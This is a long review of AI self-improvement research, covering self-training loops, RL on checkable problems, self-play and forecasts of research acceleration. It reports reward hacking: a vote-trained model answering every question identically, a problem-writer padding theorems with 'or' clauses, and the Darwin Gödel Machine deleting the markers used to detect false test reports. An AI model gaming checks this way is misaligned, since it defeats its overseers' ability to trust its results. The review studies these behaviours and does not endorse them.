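The best-known prediction about these loops comes from a discussion on the forum LessWrong in late 2023. The essay *Planning in LLMs* had suggested that a language model might learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did, if an existing model ranked its output. In the comments, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked where the improvement would come from. AlphaZero improves by searching a game tree that contains all the information about the game. An existing language model contains nothing like that, so Gwern expected the new model to end up producing some strange string of text that happened to be ranked highly.

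Another commenter, faul_sname, agreed that there would be no "ChatGPT-Zero", meaning a chatbot trained from the start without any human text or judgements. But faul_sname thought a model already trained on a lot of text might teach itself to recover from errors. It could insert a mistake into a sound chain of reasoning, try to find and repair it, and then compare the repair with the original. faul_sname argued that the gains would be limited, but that nothing showed the limit was low.

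Gwern replied in the same *Planning in LLMs* thread that such gains had always run out quickly: "You can't train more than 2 or 3 iterations before it stops working." Gwern argued that a model trained to produce only its better outputs soon can't distinguish them from worse ones, and that there could be no ChatGPT-Zero "as currently constituted" because it would stall or collapse after a few rounds.

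This forecast was more careful than most. It specified a recipe and a number of rounds, and treated theorem proving as a different kind of problem. It also identified what was missing, a way for the model to seek out new data. Gwern imagined a system that worked through a large tree of arguments, found the uncertain premise that affected the most conclusions, and asked a person about it. When someone objected that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-V3 had learned mostly from transcripts by its predecessor, Gwern answered that the recordings were real. The photographs in Noisy Student were also real.

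Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more hopeful. He wrote in *Import AI 353* (2023) that models had recently become good enough that people could "bootstrap them towards greater performance", at least selectively and in limited ways. His example was a study in which the model trained only on solutions that had passed an outside check, so he and Gwern could both be right.

For loops without such a check, "2 or 3 iterations" has been a good rule of thumb for how long gains last, as Song and colleagues' results and the SPIN experiments show. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reported an exception. It added a third task to the self-rewarding loop, in which the model also judged its own judgements and trained on the result, to help its judging keep pace with its answers. The share of a Llama 3 model's answers that the GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length,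 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, with gains in all four rounds.

Counting rounds stops making sense when the model generates new answers at every training step. *TTRL* (2025), by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, used the majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model trained on fresh votes many times over. Qwen2.5-Math-7B practised on the questions of a difficult mathematics contest, without the answers, and its accuracy on them rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. A single attempt by the trained model was more accurate than a majority vote among the original model's answers, so the training exceeded the ceiling in the simple example. This happened because learning from one question carried over to others, which changed later votes.

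This is the best evidence that a self-judging loop can last, but the contest had only 30 questions and the choice of model matters a great deal. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the same Qwen model with several kinds of reward and measured its gains on another mathematics test. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding majority answers raised it by 27.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Training therefore probably improved the model mostly by bringing out habits it had learned in pretraining, such as reasoning in code. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

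Longer training with votes has also made a model less accurate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that a vote-trained model at first improved about as fast as one trained with correct answers. On a harder set of problems, its accuracy later collapsed, although its reward kept rising. It had learned to give the same final answer to every question, so all its attempts agreed and earned the full reward. Stopping early avoided the collapse. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also avoided it, for as long as the researchers ran it. Under both remedies the model's votes stay mostly right, but stopping early gives up further progress.

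By January 2025, Gwern was much more optimistic about models that reason at length before they answer. Willison (2025) quotes a comment in which Gwern says that the point of OpenAI's o1 is largely "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model". Developers can cut the dead ends from any session that eventually reaches the right answer and train the next model on the rest, but they have to know which answers are right. The same month, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved through thousands of training steps on problems with checkable answers. Despite its name, it started from a model pretrained on human text, so it was not the chatbot from scratch that faul_sname had ruled out.

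## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

A model trained on its own majority votes can get the maximum reward by giving every question the same answer. This doesn't work when an external check, such as an answer key, software tests or a proof checker, determines the reward. Developers relied largely on training with such checks to build the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. Some researchers soon argued that this training would plateau too, because it could only bring out what a model had already learned in pretraining or because further gains would cost too much.

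### Sample, check, reinforce

The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an early version of this loop in *STaR*. They had GPT-J write out its reasoning for each question. When its answer was wrong, they showed it the right one and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the original model on all the reasoning that ended in a right answer, and repeated the process with the improved model. On a test of common sense, GPT-J reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% when trained on the answers alone.

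Google DeepMind's ReST-EM (2023) left out the hints and drew dozens of solutions for each problem. On coding problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse. Wei Liu and colleagues write that such methods stop improving once they have used up what the starting model produces.

Reinforcement learning updates the model after every batch, so the next attempts come from a slightly better model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, learned through a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

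advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

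On AIME 2024, a difficult American high school math contest, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to more than 70% over thousands of training steps. The base model did not change, so reinforcement learning accounts for the whole rise.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied a training loop much like AlphaZero's to Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems. A second program solved a fourth, bringing the total to silver-medal level, though some solutions took days. When a problem was hard, AlphaProof also trained on variants of it. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) says these variants came from a language model that was not itself being trained.

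### Likelier answers or new abilities

The best-known argument for a ceiling is that current reinforcement learning only makes a base model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues made this argument in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a runner-up for best paper at that year's NeurIPS.

Their measure was *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

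pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Such a problem looks almost hopeless when measured by average accuracy, but it usually counts as solved under pass@256.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves 60% of the problems on 60% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 36%. But with 18 or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more of the set than the trained model, and with 256 it solves practically all of it.

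Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In their own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

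A base model might get many answers right by luck, so researchers read its reasoning on the hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one right answer came with sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in coding, where a program has to pass every test. There was less evidence that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this comparison covered only two contest problems.

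Distillation from a stronger model did raise pass@k at every number of attempts. One base model's ceiling therefore does not limit a developer who can train the next model on better solutions. Even with a fixed base model, training had plenty of room left. Under all six learning algorithms the researchers compared, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

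### More attempts per problem

Yue and colleagues drew only eight attempts per problem in their own training. Raising this to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. They left open whether much more training would change the result.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a much larger increase in the number of attempts per problem. It started from a small model trained with ProRL, a method that extends reinforcement learning to thousands of steps. With 16 attempts, the model had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and more training made it worse. With 512 attempts, its mathematics scores began to rise again.

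The formula for pass@k helps explain why. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts contains a right answer only 15% of the time, and when it doesn't, the model learns nothing from the problem. With 512 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer rises to 99.4%.

Small batches can also make some correct solutions less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one correct solution can lower that of another that the batch happened to miss. In a simulation with 10,000 correct choices among 128,000, some correct choices became less likely when batches were small, but none did when batches were very large. This could explain the fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues saw, in which case the fall comes from the training recipe and a larger batch can prevent it.

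The mathematics scores do not establish whether the model learned to solve problems that its base model could not, because scores can also rise when a model becomes more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find. But the run that seemed to have plateaued had stopped improving because it had too few attempts, and the model still had more to learn.

### Combining old skills

Problems that the base model almost never solves are a better test of novelty. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether reinforcement learning creates new combinations of skills or brings out existing potential.

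Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first view in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on pairs of functions applied one after the other. The model learned to combine functions it had not seen together and to apply longer chains than it had practised. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a new skill by composing old ones.

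Training models on separate skills is usually not enough for them to combine those skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but nearly always failed problems that required both. On problems that called for a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on individual operations with training on whole tasks, such as making a series of changes to a list of numbers. Models trained on short problems were tested on problems up to three times as long as the longest they had seen in training. Those trained on whole tasks did better.

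Even practice on whole tasks can fail to improve a model. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on chains of three to five problems in modular-style arithmetic, in which each answer fed into the next problem. The model could solve each problem alone, but it improved only if its earlier training had included some two-problem chains. The paper noted that this was in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

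The learning rule may explain why these findings differ. A model that never completes a chain earns no reward, so it gets no signal about how to combine the parts. A few worked examples, or an easier chain that it sometimes completes by chance, can get learning started.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied the hardest case with *DELTA*, a collection of artificial coding problems that includes families the starting model failed on in all of many attempts. The researchers first gave partial credit to programs that passed some of their tests. After a long period with almost no full solutions, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100% on some families. The model still struggled with problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

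Studies with ordinary language models cannot rule out that the solution was in the pretraining text. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoided this problem by pretraining a small model only on known chains of symbol changes. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then let the model solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct attempts, the approach of STaR and ReST-EM, helped at first and then levelled off.

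### What pass@k can show

A low pass@k after training is good evidence that a model has lost variety, but a high pass@k before training is weaker evidence that training added nothing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the right solution. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's first network, which had random weights, had some tiny chance of playing every winning game that the final network later played, but this doesn't mean it already knew how to play Go.

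When solutions are long, it is especially hard to distinguish making a solution more likely from producing a new one. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.02%. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it completes the proof on 12% of attempts. In practice, the base model could not produce the proof, even though it could already produce every step.

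Pass@k is therefore most informative when reported with the number of attempts and what they would cost. Yue and colleagues showed that several training recipes of early 2025 reduced the range of problems their models could solve within a few hundred attempts. They presented this as a finding about those recipes and called for better exploration, longer training and tasks with several rounds of interaction. The finding is substantial, but it does not establish a limit in principle.

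*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, a later paper, shows how the range can grow. After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on puzzles, its pass@32 on hard olympiad mathematics rose from 16% to 36%. Fine-tuning on puzzle solutions contributed 7 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning added another 6, but it made the model backtrack and propose hypotheses less often. A bonus for unusual correct solutions reversed this and added the last 7 points. Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models, so 32 attempts may be too few to show whether this base model would catch up too.

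### Forecasts of slowing gains in 2025

Other forecasts were about computing power. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that developers had been increasing the computing power for reasoning training about tenfold every few months, which was possible because they had started with little. Once reasoning training used about as much as the rest of training, it could grow only as fast as the total, or roughly fourfold a year. He expected that developers might reach that point within about a year and that progress in reasoning could then slow, but he did not predict that it would stop.

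Suppose reinforcement learning initially costs 0.1% as much as pretraining. Making it a thousand times larger only doubles the total cost of training, but the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 times the cost of pretraining to 11 times.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) made a more pessimistic calculation in *How Well Does RL Scale?* He read OpenAI's published graphs as showing that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning improved scores about as much as letting the model think 100 times as long. He argued that reinforcement learning could not be increased cheaply for much longer, and that another gain comparable to a new generation of GPT models might take a million times as much of it. He credited most of the progress in reasoning models to their longer reasoning, which reinforcement learning had made possible.

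Later that year, Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves that also imply shrinking gains, but switching to more precise arithmetic raised the ceiling without any increase in computing. Ord's graphs came from particular models and could not include the effect of later improvements to the method.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Scores kept rising. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem that no AI system had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so its scores can no longer be used to tell whether models are improving.

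AI systems have also produced results on problems whose answers were unknown. That same month, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed that month. Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

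These results contradict any forecast that AI mathematics would stall at its 2025 level. They are weaker evidence against You and Ord, who forecast how much a given increase in reinforcement learning would improve performance. Developers have not published how much reinforcement learning they used, and they changed much else in the same period, including pretraining, learning algorithms and the number of agents working together. A search by 10,000 agents uses a great deal of computing after training, which fits Ord's emphasis on longer reasoning.

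Reinforcement learning still deserves a good part of the credit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed how much it can add to one fixed base model, and the training improves the step-by-step reliability that long proofs depend on. Measuring its share of the credit in frontier models would require testing the same base model on the same open problems with and without this training, and no developer has published such an experiment.

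The results also bear on the dispute over base models, because a base model without reinforcement learning would probably need more attempts to prove one of these theorems than anyone could afford to run, though nobody has counted how many. Whether the proofs count as recombinations of known steps matters less than it seemed to in 2025, since most human proofs also fit that description.

### Models that set their own problems

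Reinforcement learning needs problems of the right difficulty, and a fixed collection eventually runs short of problems that teach the model anything. One remedy is for the model to write its own. Absolute Zero (2025) did this with short computer programs. The model was given two of three things (a program, its input and its output) and had to work out the third, and the system checked the answer by running the program. When writing problems, the model tended to drift towards trivial programs.

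R-Zero (2025) extended the idea to mathematics problems in ordinary language, where no program can check the answer. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe how it works. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, attempts each one several times. If s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the Challenger earns

reward = min(s, 1 − s) − penalty for repetition

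The reward is highest when half the attempts agree. If nine of ten agree, the question is probably too easy, and the reward is only 0.1 before the penalty. The Solver then trains on the questions, treating its own majority answer to each as correct.

Li and colleagues tested R-Zero on a 4-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests. Its average rose to 49.1 after three rounds but fell back to 42.9 by the fifth. They suspected that repetitive questions caused the fall, though the voting could also have done so. R-Zero penalised similar wording only within a single batch, so the Challenger could reuse questions from earlier rounds or change the story and keep the mathematics, for example by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. By the last round, GPT-4o classified 84% of the new questions as equivalent to earlier ones,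 up from 71%.

R-Diverse keeps a record of earlier questions. A separate coding model turns each question into a short program with the story removed, and the Challenger loses reward if this program resembles earlier ones. The Solver also reviews some old questions in each round. With these changes, the average rose to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. The Solver still learned from majority votes, so the votes alone cannot explain R-Zero's fall. Removing the penalty for resembling earlier questions lowered the final average by 3 points, the largest drop from any single change.

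Five rounds are too few to show that R-Diverse will keep improving. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds in a somewhat different test. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began a lasting decline in round 9. To detect the end of useful training, they fitted a small language model to each round's questions and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. This difference fell to zero in round 3, one round before the peak, while four common warning signs gave no clear signal. However, the measure detects novelty rather than usefulness, since random text would also be hard to predict.

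*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a survey, found that most research on such loops concerns subjects with checkable answers. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the use of software tools. One copy of a model wrote requests together with the correct tool calls, and another copy learned to produce those calls. The second copy's average score nearly doubled from a low starting point. People still chose the subject areas and the mix of tasks.

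### Solver, Conjecturer and Guide

Bailey and colleagues addressed both the checking and the choice of problems. They worked with theorems in Lean, so a proof checker decided every result, and they added a third role to judge whether a new problem was worth solving. All three roles began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write proofs. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, repeats these steps:

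1. For each target theorem that the Solver has not yet proved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The Solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and for how clearly it is stated.
4. The Solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proves in at most half its attempts.
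5. The Conjecturer trains on a reward that multiplies the theorem's difficulty by the Guide's score.

The difficulty reward for a new theorem is 1 − s, where s is the share of the Solver's attempts that prove it. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. For example, a theorem proved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75 for difficulty. If the Guide's score is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

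Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to exploit the difficulty reward by writing long conclusions made of many claims joined by "or". Such a theorem looks complicated, but a proof has to establish only one of the claims. Over 80% of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The Solver could prove more of the new theorems than before, but this did not help it prove more of the targets. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as simple as the targets.

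The main experiment used 3,323 problems, from school to undergraduate level. Bailey and colleagues counted how many the Solver had proved at least once and fitted the counts with the type of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used. The curve's ceiling was 7% higher than that of the best form of plain reinforcement learning they tried, and the Solver passed that method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. Self-Guided Self-Play also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that plain reinforcement learning never solved, although it had twice as many attempts in that comparison.

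After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had also solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover. But the larger model had only four attempts per problem, while the smaller one had produced 6.3 million outputs, or about 1,900 per problem, and had trained on those problems. The result shows that a small model can make up for its size by training at length on a fixed set of problems, but not that it is better at mathematics in general.

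Removing parts of the system showed which ones mattered:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Conjecturer does not learn | better than plain reinforcement learning, but the Solver soon masters its theorems |
| Conjecturer does not see the unsolved targets, and no Guide | no better than plain reinforcement learning |

Most of the gain therefore came from aiming new problems at unsolved ones. The Guide added 1.6 points, not much more than the 1.1% by which the fitted ceiling varied when the researchers left out part of the data. It might help more in longer runs, because the Conjecturer started producing large numbers of bad theorems only after about 4 million outputs.

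The learning algorithm also mattered. With one popular algorithm, the Solver soon gave nearly the same proof on every attempt at a theorem, so it proved a given theorem either every time or never. The Conjecturer earns no reward in either case, and both the Solver and the Conjecturer stopped improving.

People and other models had also helped set up the loop. The researchers read the Conjecturer's theorems during a long trial run and revised the Guide's instructions to exclude the flaws they found. GPT-5 mini removed impossible problems, and the Guide learned from GPT-4.1 mini's examples how to format its scores. During the run itself, only Lean checked the proofs.

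### Keeping a loop going

Wei Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for a loop to last. The roles have to improve together, so that a stronger Solver leads to better problems and checking. The model's size or thinking time has to grow as the problems become richer. And the system has to look for outside information that suits its current ability, such as documents about a topic on which it keeps failing.

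They tested part of this account on the three kinds of coding problem from Absolute Zero, using epiplexity to estimate how much a model could learn from them. Working out a program from its input and output offered much more to learn than the other two kinds. As the Solver's size increased, it learned more structure up to a point and then less, perhaps because larger Solvers could memorise the examples instead. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount to be learned fluctuated rather than growing steadily.

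Self-Guided Self-Play only partly meets these conditions. Its Conjecturer improves along with the Solver, but its Guide never learns and its models stay the same size. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to require a Guide that learns which intermediate problems are useful. Wei Liu and colleagues' experiments were small, and few researchers have tested epiplexity as a measure, so the evidence that their conditions explain why loops stall is stronger than the evidence that meeting them will keep a loop going.

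## AI systems that speed up AI research

AlphaGo Zero improved its network through self-play, but it never changed its learning algorithm or search method. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems also improve these methods, as Lenat had hoped Eurisko would.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says "We are not there yet". The evidence so far is about partial versions of this, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work while people direct it.

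### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves a computer program by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a program from a store of earlier attempts, favouring those with high scores.
2. Have Gemini, Google's language model, propose changes to the code.
3. Run the new program and score it with an automatic test.
4. Add it to the store if it is promising.

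AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%.

Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, so that last result completes a feedback loop, but a very weak one. If each saving led to another one-hundredth as large, all the later savings together would add about 1% to the first. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said each cycle took months.

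The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code. That code is the software that gives the agent's language model its tools and instructions. The researchers tested each new version on real programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from public software projects, rose from 20% to 50%.

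The gain came partly from letting the agent that did the editing change, and partly from letting new versions build on any earlier one. When the editing agent stayed the same throughout, the best version solved 39%. When each version could build only on the latest one, the figure was 23%, because one bad change made all later changes harder. The full system performed about as well as the best open-source agents that people had designed by hand. Its language model never changed, so the system could learn to use the model better but could not improve the model itself.

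Like Eurisko, the Darwin Gödel Machine found a way to cheat. The researchers gave it the task of stopping agents from reporting tests they had never run. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

### Returns to research effort

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research. They looked only at improvements in software, such as algorithms, training methods and data, and not at better chips. Software efficiency doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work.

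Their central quantity, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, the effort must double twice, or quadruple, to double efficiency once.

Now assume that AI systems do the research and that effort grows in step with efficiency, since the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers after each doubling. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

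2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Each compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 0.71 times as long |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | the same |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | twice as long |

At r = 2, even infinitely many doublings take only about 41 months in total, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite within three and a half years. In reality, r would fall as software approached the best that the chips allow. At r = 0.5, efficiency keeps rising in a straight line, so each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency always doubles again eventually.

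This r differs from the one in Turing's atomic pile because people or machines keep working no matter how hard the next improvement is. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but doesn't imply a plateau.

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast efficiency and effort have grown. If efficiency doubles while cumulative effort grows by half, r is about 1.7. Eth and Davidson used data from several areas of machine learning and computer science, with the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They concluded that efficiency has probably been growing faster than effort, which puts r above 1. In later work at the research organisation Forethought, Davidson used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Across that range, each doubling of efficiency could take between 0.6 and 2.8 times as long as the last. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated an r of about 0.8 for the chess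 program Stockfish.

So the estimates suggest acceleration but don't settle the matter. Counting researchers is also a crude measure, because their computers improved enormously over the same years. If faster computers helped produce better algorithms, these estimates of r are too high for a world with a fixed number of chips.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI the tests need a lot of computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

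software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With the same amount of computing, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. Even these figures may be too high, because the formula behind them assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing, whereas a thousand researchers with no chips could not find out which of their ideas work.

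When this formula is combined with the model above, and efficiency gains increase only the labour, the doublings speed up only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which is well above the middle estimate of 1.2. If the gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs in the same proportion, both inputs grow together and the threshold goes back to 1. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a better algorithm lets the next experiment use less compute, or whether useful experiments have to keep growing with the models they test.

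Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and that this could continue. They give a similar answer to a second objection, that training each new model can take months. Once algorithms are twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model on the same chips in half the time. Shorter runs use up part of the efficiency gain, though, which could otherwise go toward training better models.

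### Lambert and Naam

Two sceptics published detailed arguments in 2026, when AI systems were already writing much of the leading companies' code, but neither predicted that progress would stop.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) that an intelligence explosion requires three things. The loop has to be closed, so that models can keep producing better models, each step has to be larger than the last, and the loop has to keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert expected friction to undermine all three, and thought that progress would look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

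His most specific argument is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's prediction error on a test set. But a model with a lower error isn't always more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures at once. He estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in doing so without making the model worse at other things. He also expects more agents to produce more repetition. He cites a general reason to expect this, the "complexity brake", which is Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

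In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If a loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself, his estimate puts this one at 0.1 to 0.2. In Turing's sum, a loop that weak would increase an initial improvement by a total of 11% to 25% before dying away.

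Naam also argued that ideas were getting harder to find, that keeping up the pace of progress took exponentially more resources, and that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. He still expected AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same, and he asked for better data.

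### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better data came within six weeks, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

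The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives as a best guess that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than the original, in which mathematics drives more of the progress at the top. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 until then:

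| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making almost as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, and at the low end of the range across methods there is hardly any acceleration. To explain why the figure was lower with all developers included, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that the speed had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of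 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends on models that outsiders had not seen. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as following an unchanged trend except for a single jump at a model called Mythos. That reading no longer fits when Anthropic's newer internal models are included.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying that it could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check the analysis behind this finding.

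The removals matter because Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

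### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. Other factors had probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

But a company also needs computing power for research experiments, and Tadepalli argues that this changes the answer. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If labour and research computing grow in the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the faster software progress in Greenblatt's formula, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli's own conclusion is that AI's share falls below half.

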